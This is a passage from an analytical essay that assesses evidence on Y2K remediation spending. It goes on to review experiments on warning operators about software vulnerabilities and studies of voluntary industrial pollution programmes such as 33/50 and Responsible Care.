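One explanation was that the late starters depended less on computers. *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, by Barton, reported that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, gave this answer when critics pointed to Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. It is plausible for poor countries, but Quiggin called it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He added that less advanced countries should have suffered more, because they relied more on old programs. The explanation also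 fits large companies poorly. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), finished three weeks before the date change, noted that British firms such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic used similar equipment and did nothing.

The Cooperation Center also used dependence on computers to explain why some countries spent much more than others. But its index already adjusts for the number of automated systems, and Sweden's figure is still about 160 times Bulgaria's. The number of computers therefore cannot explain a gap of that size, though closer connections between them might explain part of it.

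A better explanation is that repair became much cheaper. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998 because programmers would be scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the price to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. An accounting program of 300,000 lines would have cost at least $300,000 to repair in 1996 and perhaps $10,000 in late 1999. Late starters could also skip equipment that others had found harmless. At these prices, Italy and Spain could plausibly have become ready quickly, although an analyst in Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited* called the idea "ridiculous" because the United States had taken five or six years.

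Quiggin answered that if copying worked so well, Australia should have waited and copied too. That is a fair point about a small country, but if everyone had waited, nobody would have written the tools or tested the equipment. The late starters were to some extent free riding on the early ones. A large bank in 1996 also could not have known that the price would fall.

Multinational companies did some of the late starters' repairs for them. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget covered work at its foreign factories, help for its Asian suppliers, and overtime for the staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy over New Year. Such work helps to explain why networks and large plants kept running, but Motorola's did not extend to Italian town halls. Other organisations had extra staff on standby or switched to manual operation, which the Senate committee thought might have prevented more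 failures. Quiggin recommended a similar approach, although keeping technicians on standby also costs money.

Countries may also have had more failures than they admitted. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the former chairman of the Senate committee said many people abroad were simply embarrassed. The committee listed computer failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, trouble in 20 small Italian town governments, and faults in Telecom Italia's signalling and billing. It warned that it could not verify each incident or be sure that the date had caused it.

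Underreporting could not have hidden a large disaster, since journalists would have noticed, for example, a week-long power cut in Milan. The unreported failures must have been mostly small or brief, and fixing systems only after they fail works best for failures of that kind.

Surveys cited in the same list suggested that about 5 percent of private firms in Britain had computer failures, while more than 15 percent of small businesses in France had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems. If Britain did far more to prepare than France, as Quiggin believed, this difference is consistent with the programmes having prevented failures. But the surveys may have counted different kinds of problems, and the French figure covers only small businesses.

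### Was the fault real?

The year 2000 problem was real, and in some places it was serious. In 1986 Anderson worked for a British bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary current accounts. The board had already approved the software, and the manager resigned. The bank later spent a lot of money repairing the fault he had described.

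Smaller faults were very common. In a passage Quiggin quotes, the President's Council reported that surveys before the date change found over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K failures, almost all of them unknown to the public. The Council took this as a sign that most such failures could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin saw it as support for fix on failure in most large organisations too. Both readings are reasonable, but many of these companies had Y2K teams at work when the failures occurred, so the surveys are weaker evidence of how companies without such teams would have coped.

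Quiggin repeated his main argument 25 years later in a blog post, *Y2K*, and complained that there had still been almost no serious research on costs and benefits. One reader replied that he had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s and had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Such samples spoil, so even a short failure creates an urgent backlog. The reader was anonymous and nobody can check his account, but it describes the kind of case in which waiting would be dangerous. Quiggin accepted that in large organisations with critical systems "the remediation effort was a success". He objected to making everyone else do the same, and recalled that his own organisation, which mainly produced reports, had been advised to check its microwave ovens.

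### Was repairing it in advance worth the cost?

The answer depends mainly on how likely a system was to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose it costs $300 to check a machine and make it safe. If 2 percent of such machines would otherwise fail, the check pays for itself when a failure would cost more than $15,000. If only 0.001 percent would fail, a failure would have to cost more than $30 million.

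After tests in late 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lowered its estimate of the failure rate for chips built into machinery. It had earlier warned that owners might have to replace millions of chips, most of them hard to reach. The revised estimate is valuable evidence because it comes from tests, so it depends less on how much repair work people had done than the quiet New Year does. But the committee did not say whether the tests included equipment that owners had already replaced.

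Even before the tests, people had reasons to doubt the high estimate. Quiggin pointed out that a machine that depended on the right date would stop whenever someone changed its battery, so designers were unlikely to build one. For a chip to cause a disaster, it had to contain a fixed date, get the century wrong, use the century for something that mattered, and set off other failures. The National Academies noted that each of these conditions was less likely than the one before. Often the only result of a chip "failure" was a wrong date in a log. But a power company could not tell from these general arguments whether its own plant was an exception.

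The Senate committee judged that the spending had been justified, because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real. That is a fair standard for decisions made at the time, but it does not justify continuing to search for chips in refrigerators and sprinklers after tests had shown that these chips rarely failed.

For small organisations, the best evidence is Anderson's study of Cambridge University. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which he thought were a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Some treated patients, others ran particle accelerators, and the colleges worked much like hotels. In July 1998 Anderson had told them there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, and only a 20 percent chance that Y2K would do no measurable damage to the economy. Each department then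 listed its systems and either tested them or asked the makers about them.

Most systems were fine, and staff could fix most of the others by resetting the date by hand in January. A wrong date did not matter for some equipment, such as a heart recorder whose tapes doctors read straight away. Failures in some home-made research instruments would inconvenience only the people who had built them. Manufacturers had supplied patches for all the major equipment that needed them. The university replaced a few systems that nobody could patch, including radiation counters, burglar alarms and electronic door controls. Even these would not have caused a catastrophe. If a door control failed, for example, a locksmith could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

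Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously disrupted the university if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. He thought that most of the effort had been wasted and that the average small business owner who had done nothing had probably acted rationally. His conclusion is more credible because he published it before the date change and had earlier been much more worried.

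Anderson's study shows that a small organisation gained little from its own repairs when others were doing the important work. The university could have safely ignored its own systems because manufacturers had written patches and banks and electricity companies were repairing theirs. Anderson said the university was still vulnerable to power cuts. The study therefore does not show that repairs were unnecessary everywhere.

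Fix on failure can also pass costs on to other people. Some merchants had not installed a free upgrade to their credit-card software, and until they did, banks charged their customers again each day for the same purchase, according to Communications of the ACM. Each merchant may have made a sensible choice for itself, but the total cost was higher than it needed to be.

Some repairs caused failures themselves. The same column described a faulty Y2K repair that stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for almost three hours. For several days afterwards, the Pentagon received only a trickle of data from five satellites. In Manatee County, Florida, a Y2K repair delayed utility bills to 20,000 customers by a month. A full assessment of the programmes would have to count failures like these against them, as well as the programmers' wages.

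The research firm IDC estimated that hype about Y2K had cost $70 billion worldwide, including overspending on repairs and the cost of contingency plans. That is a little over a fifth of the $320 billion that IDC thought the world had spent. Both figures are rough, but they imply that most of the money was not wasted, which differs greatly from Quiggin's conclusion. Logan replied to IDC that nobody complains about wasting a fire insurance premium because the house did not burn down. That is true, but a homeowner can still pay too much for insurance, and people know far more about how often houses burn than they knew about how likely Y2K failures were.

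Repairing systems before 2000 was probably worth the cost for banks, hospital laboratories and other organisations whose failure would quickly harm many people. For most small firms, and for most machinery with embedded chips, a quick check and a plan to fix any faults in January would have been enough.

### Did governments cause the repairs?

None of this shows that government action prevented failures. The US Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) predicted that firms would weigh the costs and benefits of repair for themselves, as they do with other business risks, and that in competitive markets they would spend enough to avoid significant losses and accept a few failures. This supports the view that large firms needed little prompting.

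Governments had more room to influence small firms. According to the Senate committee, half of small and medium-sized American businesses and over 90 percent of doctors' offices had yet to address the fault in February 1999, a year into the Council's work. The Council organised two weeks of action for small firms, in October 1998 and in March and April 1999. But there were more than 23 million of these firms, and the Council admitted that it was hard to find out how they were doing, before or after the date change.

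The programmes may therefore have had the most influence where repairs were least valuable. If Anderson was right, persuading a small shop to replace its computer was mostly a waste of money. Repairs that would not have happened without a programme count in its favour only if they were worth making.

Governments probably did more good by reducing duplicated work. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a general clearing house for information on medical equipment, because it could not verify claims about so many models. So hundreds of British hospitals and research institutes had to write to the same manufacturers, and Anderson complained that they all received the same evasive answers. American hospitals could look up many devices on a government website. This very likely saved them money, but nobody seems to have compared the two countries' costs.

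Australia's national government spent little on persuading others to prepare for Y2K. Of the A$544 million it spent on the problem, all but A$14 million went on its own systems. The official estimate of total Australian spending was A$12 billion. If the A$14 million prompted even 1 percent of the spending by others, that would be over A$100 million. Whether that would count as a success depends on which repairs the money bought.

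A fairly simple experiment could have shown what the persuasion achieved. Officials could have chosen small firms by lot to receive advice and visits in 1998, while other small firms received only general publicity. Researchers could then have compared the two groups' repairs by December 1999, and their failures and total costs in 2000, including harm to customers, to see whether any extra repairs were worth making. If 5 percent of the unadvised firms had failures and advice halved that rate, about 900 firms in each group would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Advised firms might have pressed suppliers in the other group to make repairs, which would have made the effect of advice look smaller. Drawing lots between whole towns would have reduced this problem but required more firms.

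Officials could have compared similar companies that had spent very different amounts on Y2K, even though they could not have withheld help from power stations at random. Anderson knew of two English water companies, one spending about £30 million and the other about 1 percent of that. The whole industry had its blue rating by June 1999. Unless the company that spent less greatly increased its spending after mid-1998, it reached the same standard for a small fraction of the price. A study of many such pairs could have shown how much of the spending was necessary. Researchers would have needed similar companies in countries with and without a programme, and independent records of their failures, to find out what governments had added.

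No government carried out such a study. According to Quiggin, Australia's official account was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. He thought this was predictable because almost everyone had supported the policy, so hardly anyone wanted to find out afterwards whether it had cost too much.

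## Do firms repair a fault when they are told about it?

No government tested whether its Y2K advice changed what firms did, but computer scientists have since run such tests on other software faults. They scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, warn some randomly chosen owners, leave the rest unwarned for a while, and then scan again to count the repairs. This avoids a weakness of the American Y2K summaries, which relied on firms' own reports.

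### The Heartbleed experiment

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers steal the private keys that protect that traffic. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014 and received heavy press coverage. Most owners of popular websites patched their servers quickly, but patching levelled off after about two weeks.

On 24 April a group of university researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They excluded embedded devices, which owners mostly could not patch. For each remaining machine, they looked up the network operator's "abuse contact", the address it publishes for complaints. They randomly split the resulting 4,648 contacts into two halves. On 28 April they emailed the first half a list of each operator's vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide, and on 7 May they emailed the second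 half.

Within a day, 20.6 percent of the operators in the first half had begun to patch, compared with 10.8 percent in the second. After eight days the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 percent, a difference of 12.7 percentage points. The researchers described this as a 47 percent increase, which is the difference as a proportion of the lower rate. They counted an operator as soon as it had patched one machine on its list, so many of those counted may still have had vulnerable machines.

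After the second email, the other half caught up, and within a couple of weeks about 57 percent of each group had responded. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a warning speeds up repair. It cannot show how many operators would never have acted without one, because the researchers had warned everyone by 7 May.

### Finding someone who can make the repair

Heartbleed was unusually famous. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) examined three lesser-known faults: industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that left machines open to connections that used the newer internet addressing system, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic.

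The researchers wrote directly to some operators' abuse contacts. For other operators, they wrote to the national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which coordinate the response to cyber incidents in their countries, or asked the American team, US-CERT, to pass the warning on. A control group received no warning. The firewall test had no true control group because the researchers had to warn everyone before a paper on the fault came out. They used the repair rate of the previous 25 days as the comparison.

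Direct emails with full details worked best. Two days after the firewall warnings, 9.8 percent of operators who were sent these emails had begun repairs, compared with 3.1 percent of those whose warnings went to national CERTs and 1.4 percent of those whose warnings went to US-CERT. After two weeks, the repair rate was 2.4 times the control rate for firewalls and three times for industrial equipment. Even so, at most 18 percent of operators acted. Warnings about the servers used for flooding had no significant effect, possibly because willing operators had already acted after earlier campaigns.

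The researchers also varied the message. A long email explaining how they had found the fault and how to fix it got over 50 percent more operators to act within two days than a short one. The gap later shrank and was not statistically significant. German and Dutch translations did worse than the English originals. Some recipients were surprised to get a message in their own language from an American university and suspected fraud.

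In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues measured how many warnings reached their recipients. In January 2016 they had a list of 44,790 vulnerable websites. All but 925 ran old versions of WordPress, a common program for building websites, and could be fixed with an update. The other 925 were among the 10,000 most popular sites and had flaws specific to each site, which their owners presumably did not know about. The researchers randomly divided the sites into five equal groups and sent two reminders over the following month.

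| Whom the researchers wrote to | WordPress sites repaired | Popular sites repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses, such as webmaster@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The registered owner | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| CERTs and similar bodies | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Warnings raised the repair rate by only about 2.5 percentage points among the WordPress sites, where many owners were installing updates anyway, and by about 10 points among the popular sites. A small part of the increase among popular sites was due to chance, because one supplier fixed a script used by nine of the warned sites and none of the unwarned ones. Without those nine, the repair rate for warned sites falls from 12.6 to about 11.5 percent, so most of the increase remains.

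Recipients opened only 2,064 (5.8 percent) of the 35,832 reports the researchers sent. About 40 percent of the opened reports were followed by a repair. For half of the WordPress sites in the first group, every email to the standard addresses bounced. The public register had no email address for 19 percent of WordPress owners, and spam filters stopped other messages. Hosting companies and CERTs were easier to reach but often did nothing. The five largest hosting companies in the experiment together hosted 2,082 of the sites and opened none of the reports. One hosting company threatened to sue the researchers' university. Of the 18 CERTs that responded, 10 opened no reports, and the researchers suspected that these had not forwarded the warnings.

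Finding the right person to tell about a fault has not become easier. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) notes that vulnerabilities and affected parties have both grown in number, and that researchers still need a way to find reliable contact details on that scale.

### Does it matter who sends the warning?

Site owners have good reason to distrust an email from a stranger about a security flaw, so a letter or a respected name might help. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, tested this on 4,754 websites with a data protection fault that exposed their owners to legal liability. They varied the medium (letter or email), the sender (a university law group, a university computer science group or a private citizen) and the reason given for acting.

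After the first message, 44.4 percent of owners who were sent a letter had made the repair, compared with 33.7 percent of those sent an email and 7.0 percent of those sent nothing. These percentages are calculated from the shares of sites still faulty, which Maass gave in a conference talk. The effects are far larger than those for WordPress sites, perhaps partly because the owners themselves were liable, whereas a flaw in a WordPress site may mainly harm its visitors.

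The sender made less difference than the reason given. The share of owners who made the repair was 45.0 percent when the law group contacted them, 40.1 percent for the citizen and 38.6 percent for the computer scientists, and the gap between the law group and the citizen could be due to chance. The repair rate was 30.4 percent when the message appealed to visitors' privacy, 43.4 percent when it referred to the EU's data protection law, and 49.9 percent when it added that the law provides for fines. The rate was highest, at 60.6 percent, for letters from the law group that mentioned fines. It was 18.0 percent for emails from the computer scientists about privacy.

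None of these senders was a public authority, so the trial does not show whether official standing raises repair rates. In an earlier experiment described by Stock and colleagues, Çetin and others sent 480 abuse reports to hosting companies and site owners under the names of senders with different reputations. They found no evidence that reputation improved the clean-up rate. In the trial by Li and colleagues, warnings sent through US-CERT did no better than sending no warning, but this is also little evidence about official standing because US-CERT may never have passed them on. One national CERT that should have heard from US-CERT said it had received nothing.

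A regulator's letter might still work better than a professor's, since the regulator can impose the fine that the letter mentions. To find out, researchers would have to send the same letter from both a regulator and a professor.

### Government warning services

In January 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began warning organisations about flaws that criminals use to install ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Congress had required the programme, the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, in a 2022 law. The pilot is part of a task force that CISA leads with the FBI, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*.

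CISA looks for vulnerable systems at organisations that run critical infrastructure, and its regional staff contact the owners. Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023) reported that each warning gives the device's make, model and network address, how CISA found the flaw and how to deal with it. Recipients can also check that the sender is genuine. These steps should avoid several of the problems the university researchers had with bounced emails and suspicious readers.

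CISA describes in *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* how it sent 1,754 warnings in 2023 and then rescanned the devices. Executive Gov (2024) reported that in 852 cases, or 49 percent, the owner had patched the device, protected it in some other way or taken it offline.

That rate is higher than in most of the trials, but it includes repairs that owners would have made anyway. In the Heartbleed experiment, 26.8 percent of operators who received no warning patched within the same eight days, so about two thirds of the repairs by warned operators would have happened regardless. If the same was true of CISA's recipients, its warnings caused about 270 repairs. The ratio from the WordPress sites would give about 80, and the ratio from the popular sites about 700. CISA's recipients may not resemble any of these groups, so the true number could fall outside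 this range.

CISA could measure the effect of its warnings without withholding help from anyone. If its regional staff cannot contact every owner on the same day, they could contact them in random order and compare the repair rate among owners already warned with the rate among those still waiting.

Services that firms have to sign up for are harder to judge, because part of any improvement at those firms is likely to be a selection effect. CISA also offers free regular scanning, and claims that organisations using it typically reduce their exposure by 40 percent within a year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service, Early Warning, for organisations that register.

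Over 75 percent of hijacked websites were cleaned up when Google could contact the owner directly, compared with 43 percent when it only put a warning in its search results. But Google could contact only owners who had registered for its website tools, and they may have been more diligent to begin with, so direct contact may not explain the whole difference.

The number of extra repairs depends on how many firms a government can reach and how much a warning raises their repair rate. If 10,000 firms have a fault, a government can reach 60 percent of them, and a warning raises the repair rate among those firms by 13 percentage points, the warnings produce 6,000 × 0.13 = 780 extra repairs. The 13 points are close to the Heartbleed result. That result was an average over all the contacts, including those whose email bounced, so the effect on operators who got the message was probably a little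 larger.

If 27 percent of firms would have made the repair anyway, the government will count 2,400 repairs among the 6,000 firms it reached but will have caused only 780 of them. About 6,500 of the 10,000 firms will still have the fault. Reaching 90 percent of firms instead of 60 would raise the number of extra repairs to 1,170. But if only 5.8 percent of firms open the warning, as in the experiment by Stock and colleagues, it can cause at most 580 extra repairs, however persuasive the text is.

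### Ignorance, inability or unwillingness

CISA explains in *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot updates* that it set up the pilot because many organisations may not know they have a dangerous flaw. This fits well with the results for popular websites, where almost none of the unwarned owners fixed the flaw. Most owners of hijacked websites who commented also said they had not known about the problem until they got or saw a warning.

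Operators who were emailed about Heartbleed knew about the flaw but not about all of their vulnerable machines. Seventeen of them answered a survey, and all said they had started repairs before the email came. They most often said that the remaining machines had been missed by their own scans or were not under their direct control. The sample is small and includes only people who had replied positively to the email, but firms had the same difficulty with Log4j. For such firms, a list of their own faulty machines is more useful than a general awareness campaign like the ones governments ran for Y2K.

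Some owners try to repair a fault but make mistakes or leave out a step. About 20 percent of the owners of hijacked websites made mistakes in the clean-up, and attackers hijacked more than 12 percent of the cleaned sites again within 30 days. With Heartbleed, attackers might already have copied a site's private key, so after patching the software the owner also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that proves a site's identity. Within a month owners had patched 73 percent of the machines that were vulnerable two days after the announcement, but only 10 percent of the popular sites among them had new certificates. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14 percent kept the old key and so gained no protection. Firms like these need clearer instructions or someone to do the work for them. The supplier that fixed nine websites with a single correction did the work for their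 owners, who did not have to change any code. Governments and firms have sometimes organised repairs in a similar way.

Unwillingness is harder to prove, because a firm that does nothing may not have read the message. The best evidence is that the wording of the data protection warnings changed the repair rate. Every owner had the same fault and needed the same repair, but about 30 percent fixed it when the warning appealed to visitors' privacy, and about 50 percent did when it cited the data protection law and its fines. At least some of the owners who ignored the appeal to privacy must therefore have been able to fix their sites but decided it wasn't worth the trouble. In the two-firm model, these are firms whose own expected loss is smaller than the cost of protection.

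More information will not get these owners to act unless it changes what they expect to lose. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a stronger measure, quarantining a vulnerable machine until its owner repairs it. They saw this as potentially more effective because ordinary warnings often fail to reach the right person or to give that person a reason to act. Quarantine does both, since an owner who loses a connection will soon notice and must make the repair to get it back.

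## Do voluntary pledges change what firms do?

Few regulators can quarantine a chemical plant the way an internet provider can quarantine a vulnerable machine. When firms could act but would rather not, governments have often asked them to promise publicly that they will. A firm that thought a repair wasn't worth the cost has no obvious reason to keep such a promise. Economists have therefore looked for outside pressure on firms, above all regulatory threat, where firms expect a binding rule if voluntary action fails.

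### The law in the background

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that try to agree on a voluntary target. If they fail to agree, a law may follow. Call the cost of meeting the voluntary target *V*, the cost of obeying the law *R*, and the probability of the law *t*. The firm accepts the target if

*V* ≤ *t* × *R*

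A firm accepts a voluntary agreement if keeping it would cost no more than refusing would cost on average. The cost of keeping the agreement, *V*, can be lower than the cost of complying with regulation, *R*, even for the same cut in pollution, because the agreement gives the firm more freedom to choose its methods.

Suppose a law would make a factory halve its emissions at a cost of $1 million, and the factory could do the same in its own way for $800,000. Suppose too that the cost rises with the square of the cut, so a cut half as deep costs a quarter as much. The most that the factory will promise then depends on how likely it thinks the law is:

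| Chance of a law | Expected cost of refusing | Largest cut the factory will promise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $800,000 | 50% |
| 20% | $200,000 | 25% |
| 5% | $50,000 | 12.5% |

If the threatened law has an 80 percent chance of passing, the regulator can get everything the law would have required. At 5 percent, the factory will refuse even a 15 percent target, so the regulator has to ask for less or go without an agreement. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, so the existence of a pledge doesn't show that it is strict.

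A weak pledge may still be better than waiting for a law. If a law that would halve a factory's emissions has a 5 percent chance of passing, waiting for it cuts emissions by only 2.5 percent on average. The factory would pledge a cut of up to 12.5 percent, though it will offer less if it bargains well.

The threat of a law works less well on a large industry, because a law usually covers every firm in it. One firm among a hundred might think that its own signature lowers the chance of a law by one percentage point. If the law would cost that firm $1 million, its signature is worth $10,000 to it, and it will leave signing to the others if the pledge would cost more than that. Segerson and Miceli found that free riding of this kind can make an agreement less likely.

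A pledge may also exist because there is no threat. Lyon (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that programmes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity may be weak tools that governments turn to when political opposition has ruled out a tax. In that case *t* is close to zero from the start, and the model predicts that firms will promise little beyond what they already planned.

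### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency wrote to chief executives in stages, starting with the 600 companies that had the largest releases. About 1,300 companies joined, accounting for over 60 percent of the 1988 total, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Companies did not have to accept individual numerical targets and could leave without penalty. Members received certificates, a mention in the EPA's annual reports and a chance to learn from one another.

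The EPA announced that releases had halved by 1994, a year early. Its figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which larger plants must report by law, so they did not depend on what members chose to disclose. But they measured the total fall in releases since 1988, three years before the programme began, and not how much of that fall the programme caused.

Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, report that toxic releases fell 55 percent by 1995, with 72 percent of that fall after 1991. About 15 of the 55 percentage points therefore came before the end of the programme's first year. A company that had cut its releases from 100 tonnes to 60 by 1990 could join in 1991, make no further cuts and still count as a success.

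Some of the later cuts were not voluntary either. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was phasing out two of the 17 chemicals by 1996. Releases of those two fell by 86 percent, compared with 40 percent for the other 15. The two had made up about 14 percent of the 1988 total, so they account for roughly a quarter of the overall fall. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 also classed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, so firms could expect strict technical standards to follow. From 1989, anyone could look up a plant's releases in the register, which gave companies another reason to reduce them.

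To find out what the programme added, Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared chemical firms that joined with those that did not. To allow for the selection effect, they first estimated how likely each firm was to join, given its characteristics, and then used that probability to estimate the effect of membership on releases. They found that joining led to a statistically significant decline in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. Some of the selection effect may remain, because the researchers could not measure everything that leads firms to join, such as having a keen environmental manager.

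Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, compared member and non-member firms in a wider range of industries from 1991 to 1995 and modelled the decision to join in each year of the programme. According to Bi and Khanna, the effect found in the chemical industry disappeared once the analysis accounted for cuts firms had made before 1991 and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

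Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, compared changes in emissions at plants of member and non-member companies, excluding the two chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. She modelled joining using information about who had joined near the start. Because she did not know which plants had made commitments, she counted every plant of a member company as a participant. According to Bi and Khanna, she found significant reductions in some industries and for some routes of release, such as air or water, but not in others. Vidovic and Khanna regard her results as consistent with their own finding of no effect. *Resources* (2007), an environmental economics magazine, reported that a study excluding the same two chemicals, almost certainly hers, found that participation led to higher emissions.

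The dispute continued after better records became available. In Bi and Khanna's data, member companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of these had themselves joined the programme. Counting all 5,832 as participants would hide much of any effect. Their draft compared the 1,033 with all other eligible plants and found that participants' releases fell at an annual rate 35 percent higher. The difference extended beyond the two chemicals that the treaty was phasing out, and it came mainly from plants that joined in 1991. The published article, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also reported a faster decline among participants, but a weaker effect when membership was measured by company instead of by plant.

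Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 paper also used plant records but found no effect. Among the 2,034 plants of 197 member companies, it compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. This removes differences between companies that join and companies that do not, but it may also hide part of the programme's effect. If head office made a promise and then told every plant to cut its releases, the two groups would improve together and the comparison would show no effect.

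The programme may well have made early joiners cut their releases somewhat faster, but none of these studies supports crediting it with the whole 50 percent reduction.

### The chemical industry's own code

In October 1989, a year before the 33/50 letters went out, the American chemical industry's main trade association created a scheme called Responsible Care without the government and made all its members adopt it. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

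The scheme had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. These required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in theory have met by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year, with the chief executive signing the form, and the association did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

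The first large test came that year in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. The companies in the scheme tended to be large, well known and concentrated in chemicals, and dirtier than others in the same branch. This is understandable, since a dirty company gains most from the respectability of membership. If outsiders cannot tell members apart, membership also protects the worst of them.

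In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they warned against concluding that the scheme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the increase came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have directed critics' attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would make a useful scheme look harmful.

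Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this study had not dealt properly with the selection effect. Its second analysis relied on the few plants whose membership changed, and its data on changes in production were poor. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they looked for something that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying, and chose conditions at the company's other plants. For example, local pressure that forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes joining cheaper for the whole company, but does not itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant improves when such pressure makes Dow join, the scheme probably caused the improvement. The method fails if Dow simply copies its New Jersey equipment in Louisiana.

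In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) applied this method to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset about four years of decline. The size of the increase is doubtful, because the study's working paper found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found a 7 to 9 percent rise in air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the working paper nor the published paper found the reduction in pollution that the scheme was meant to produce.

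By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

One possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and stops production, whereas toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours. A code can help a company do what it already wants to do, but is much less able to make it pay for other people's benefit.

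These results apply only to the early version of Responsible Care. The association brought in independent certification after 2001, partly because its own leaders had found the results disappointing.

### Programmes that offered more than a certificate

Morgenstern and Pizer concluded in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that voluntary programmes probably reduce pollution by no more than 5 percent compared with a credible baseline. The paper summarises a 2007 book in which they and other researchers examined seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. One was 33/50, a US programme to reduce toxic chemical releases, and the others dealt with energy use or greenhouse gases.

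An excerpt from the book, published in Resources, reports effects ranging from zero to 28 percent, with 33/50 far above the others. All the energy programmes had effects below 10 percent. Among these, the American programme Climate Wise and a German industry declaration had the weakest results and offered the least to firms that took part. Programmes in Britain, Denmark and Japan, where incentives were greater, had the strongest results, but the difference was small.

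Denmark's agreements had the clearest penalty. Energy-intensive firms got back almost all of a new carbon tax if they agreed to an energy audit and to carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. A firm that broke the agreement had to repay the whole rebate. Estimates of the resulting savings ranged from 2 to 8 percent, and the highest came from a study of only a few firms.

In Britain, about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible, joined agreements that accompanied an energy tax. Firms could meet their targets by cutting energy use or by buying emission rights from others. In the first two years, total emissions were well below the targets. Few firms traded rights, and the price was low, which suggests that most found their targets easy. The scheme had numerical targets, checks and money at stake, but it seems to have added little because the targets were undemanding.

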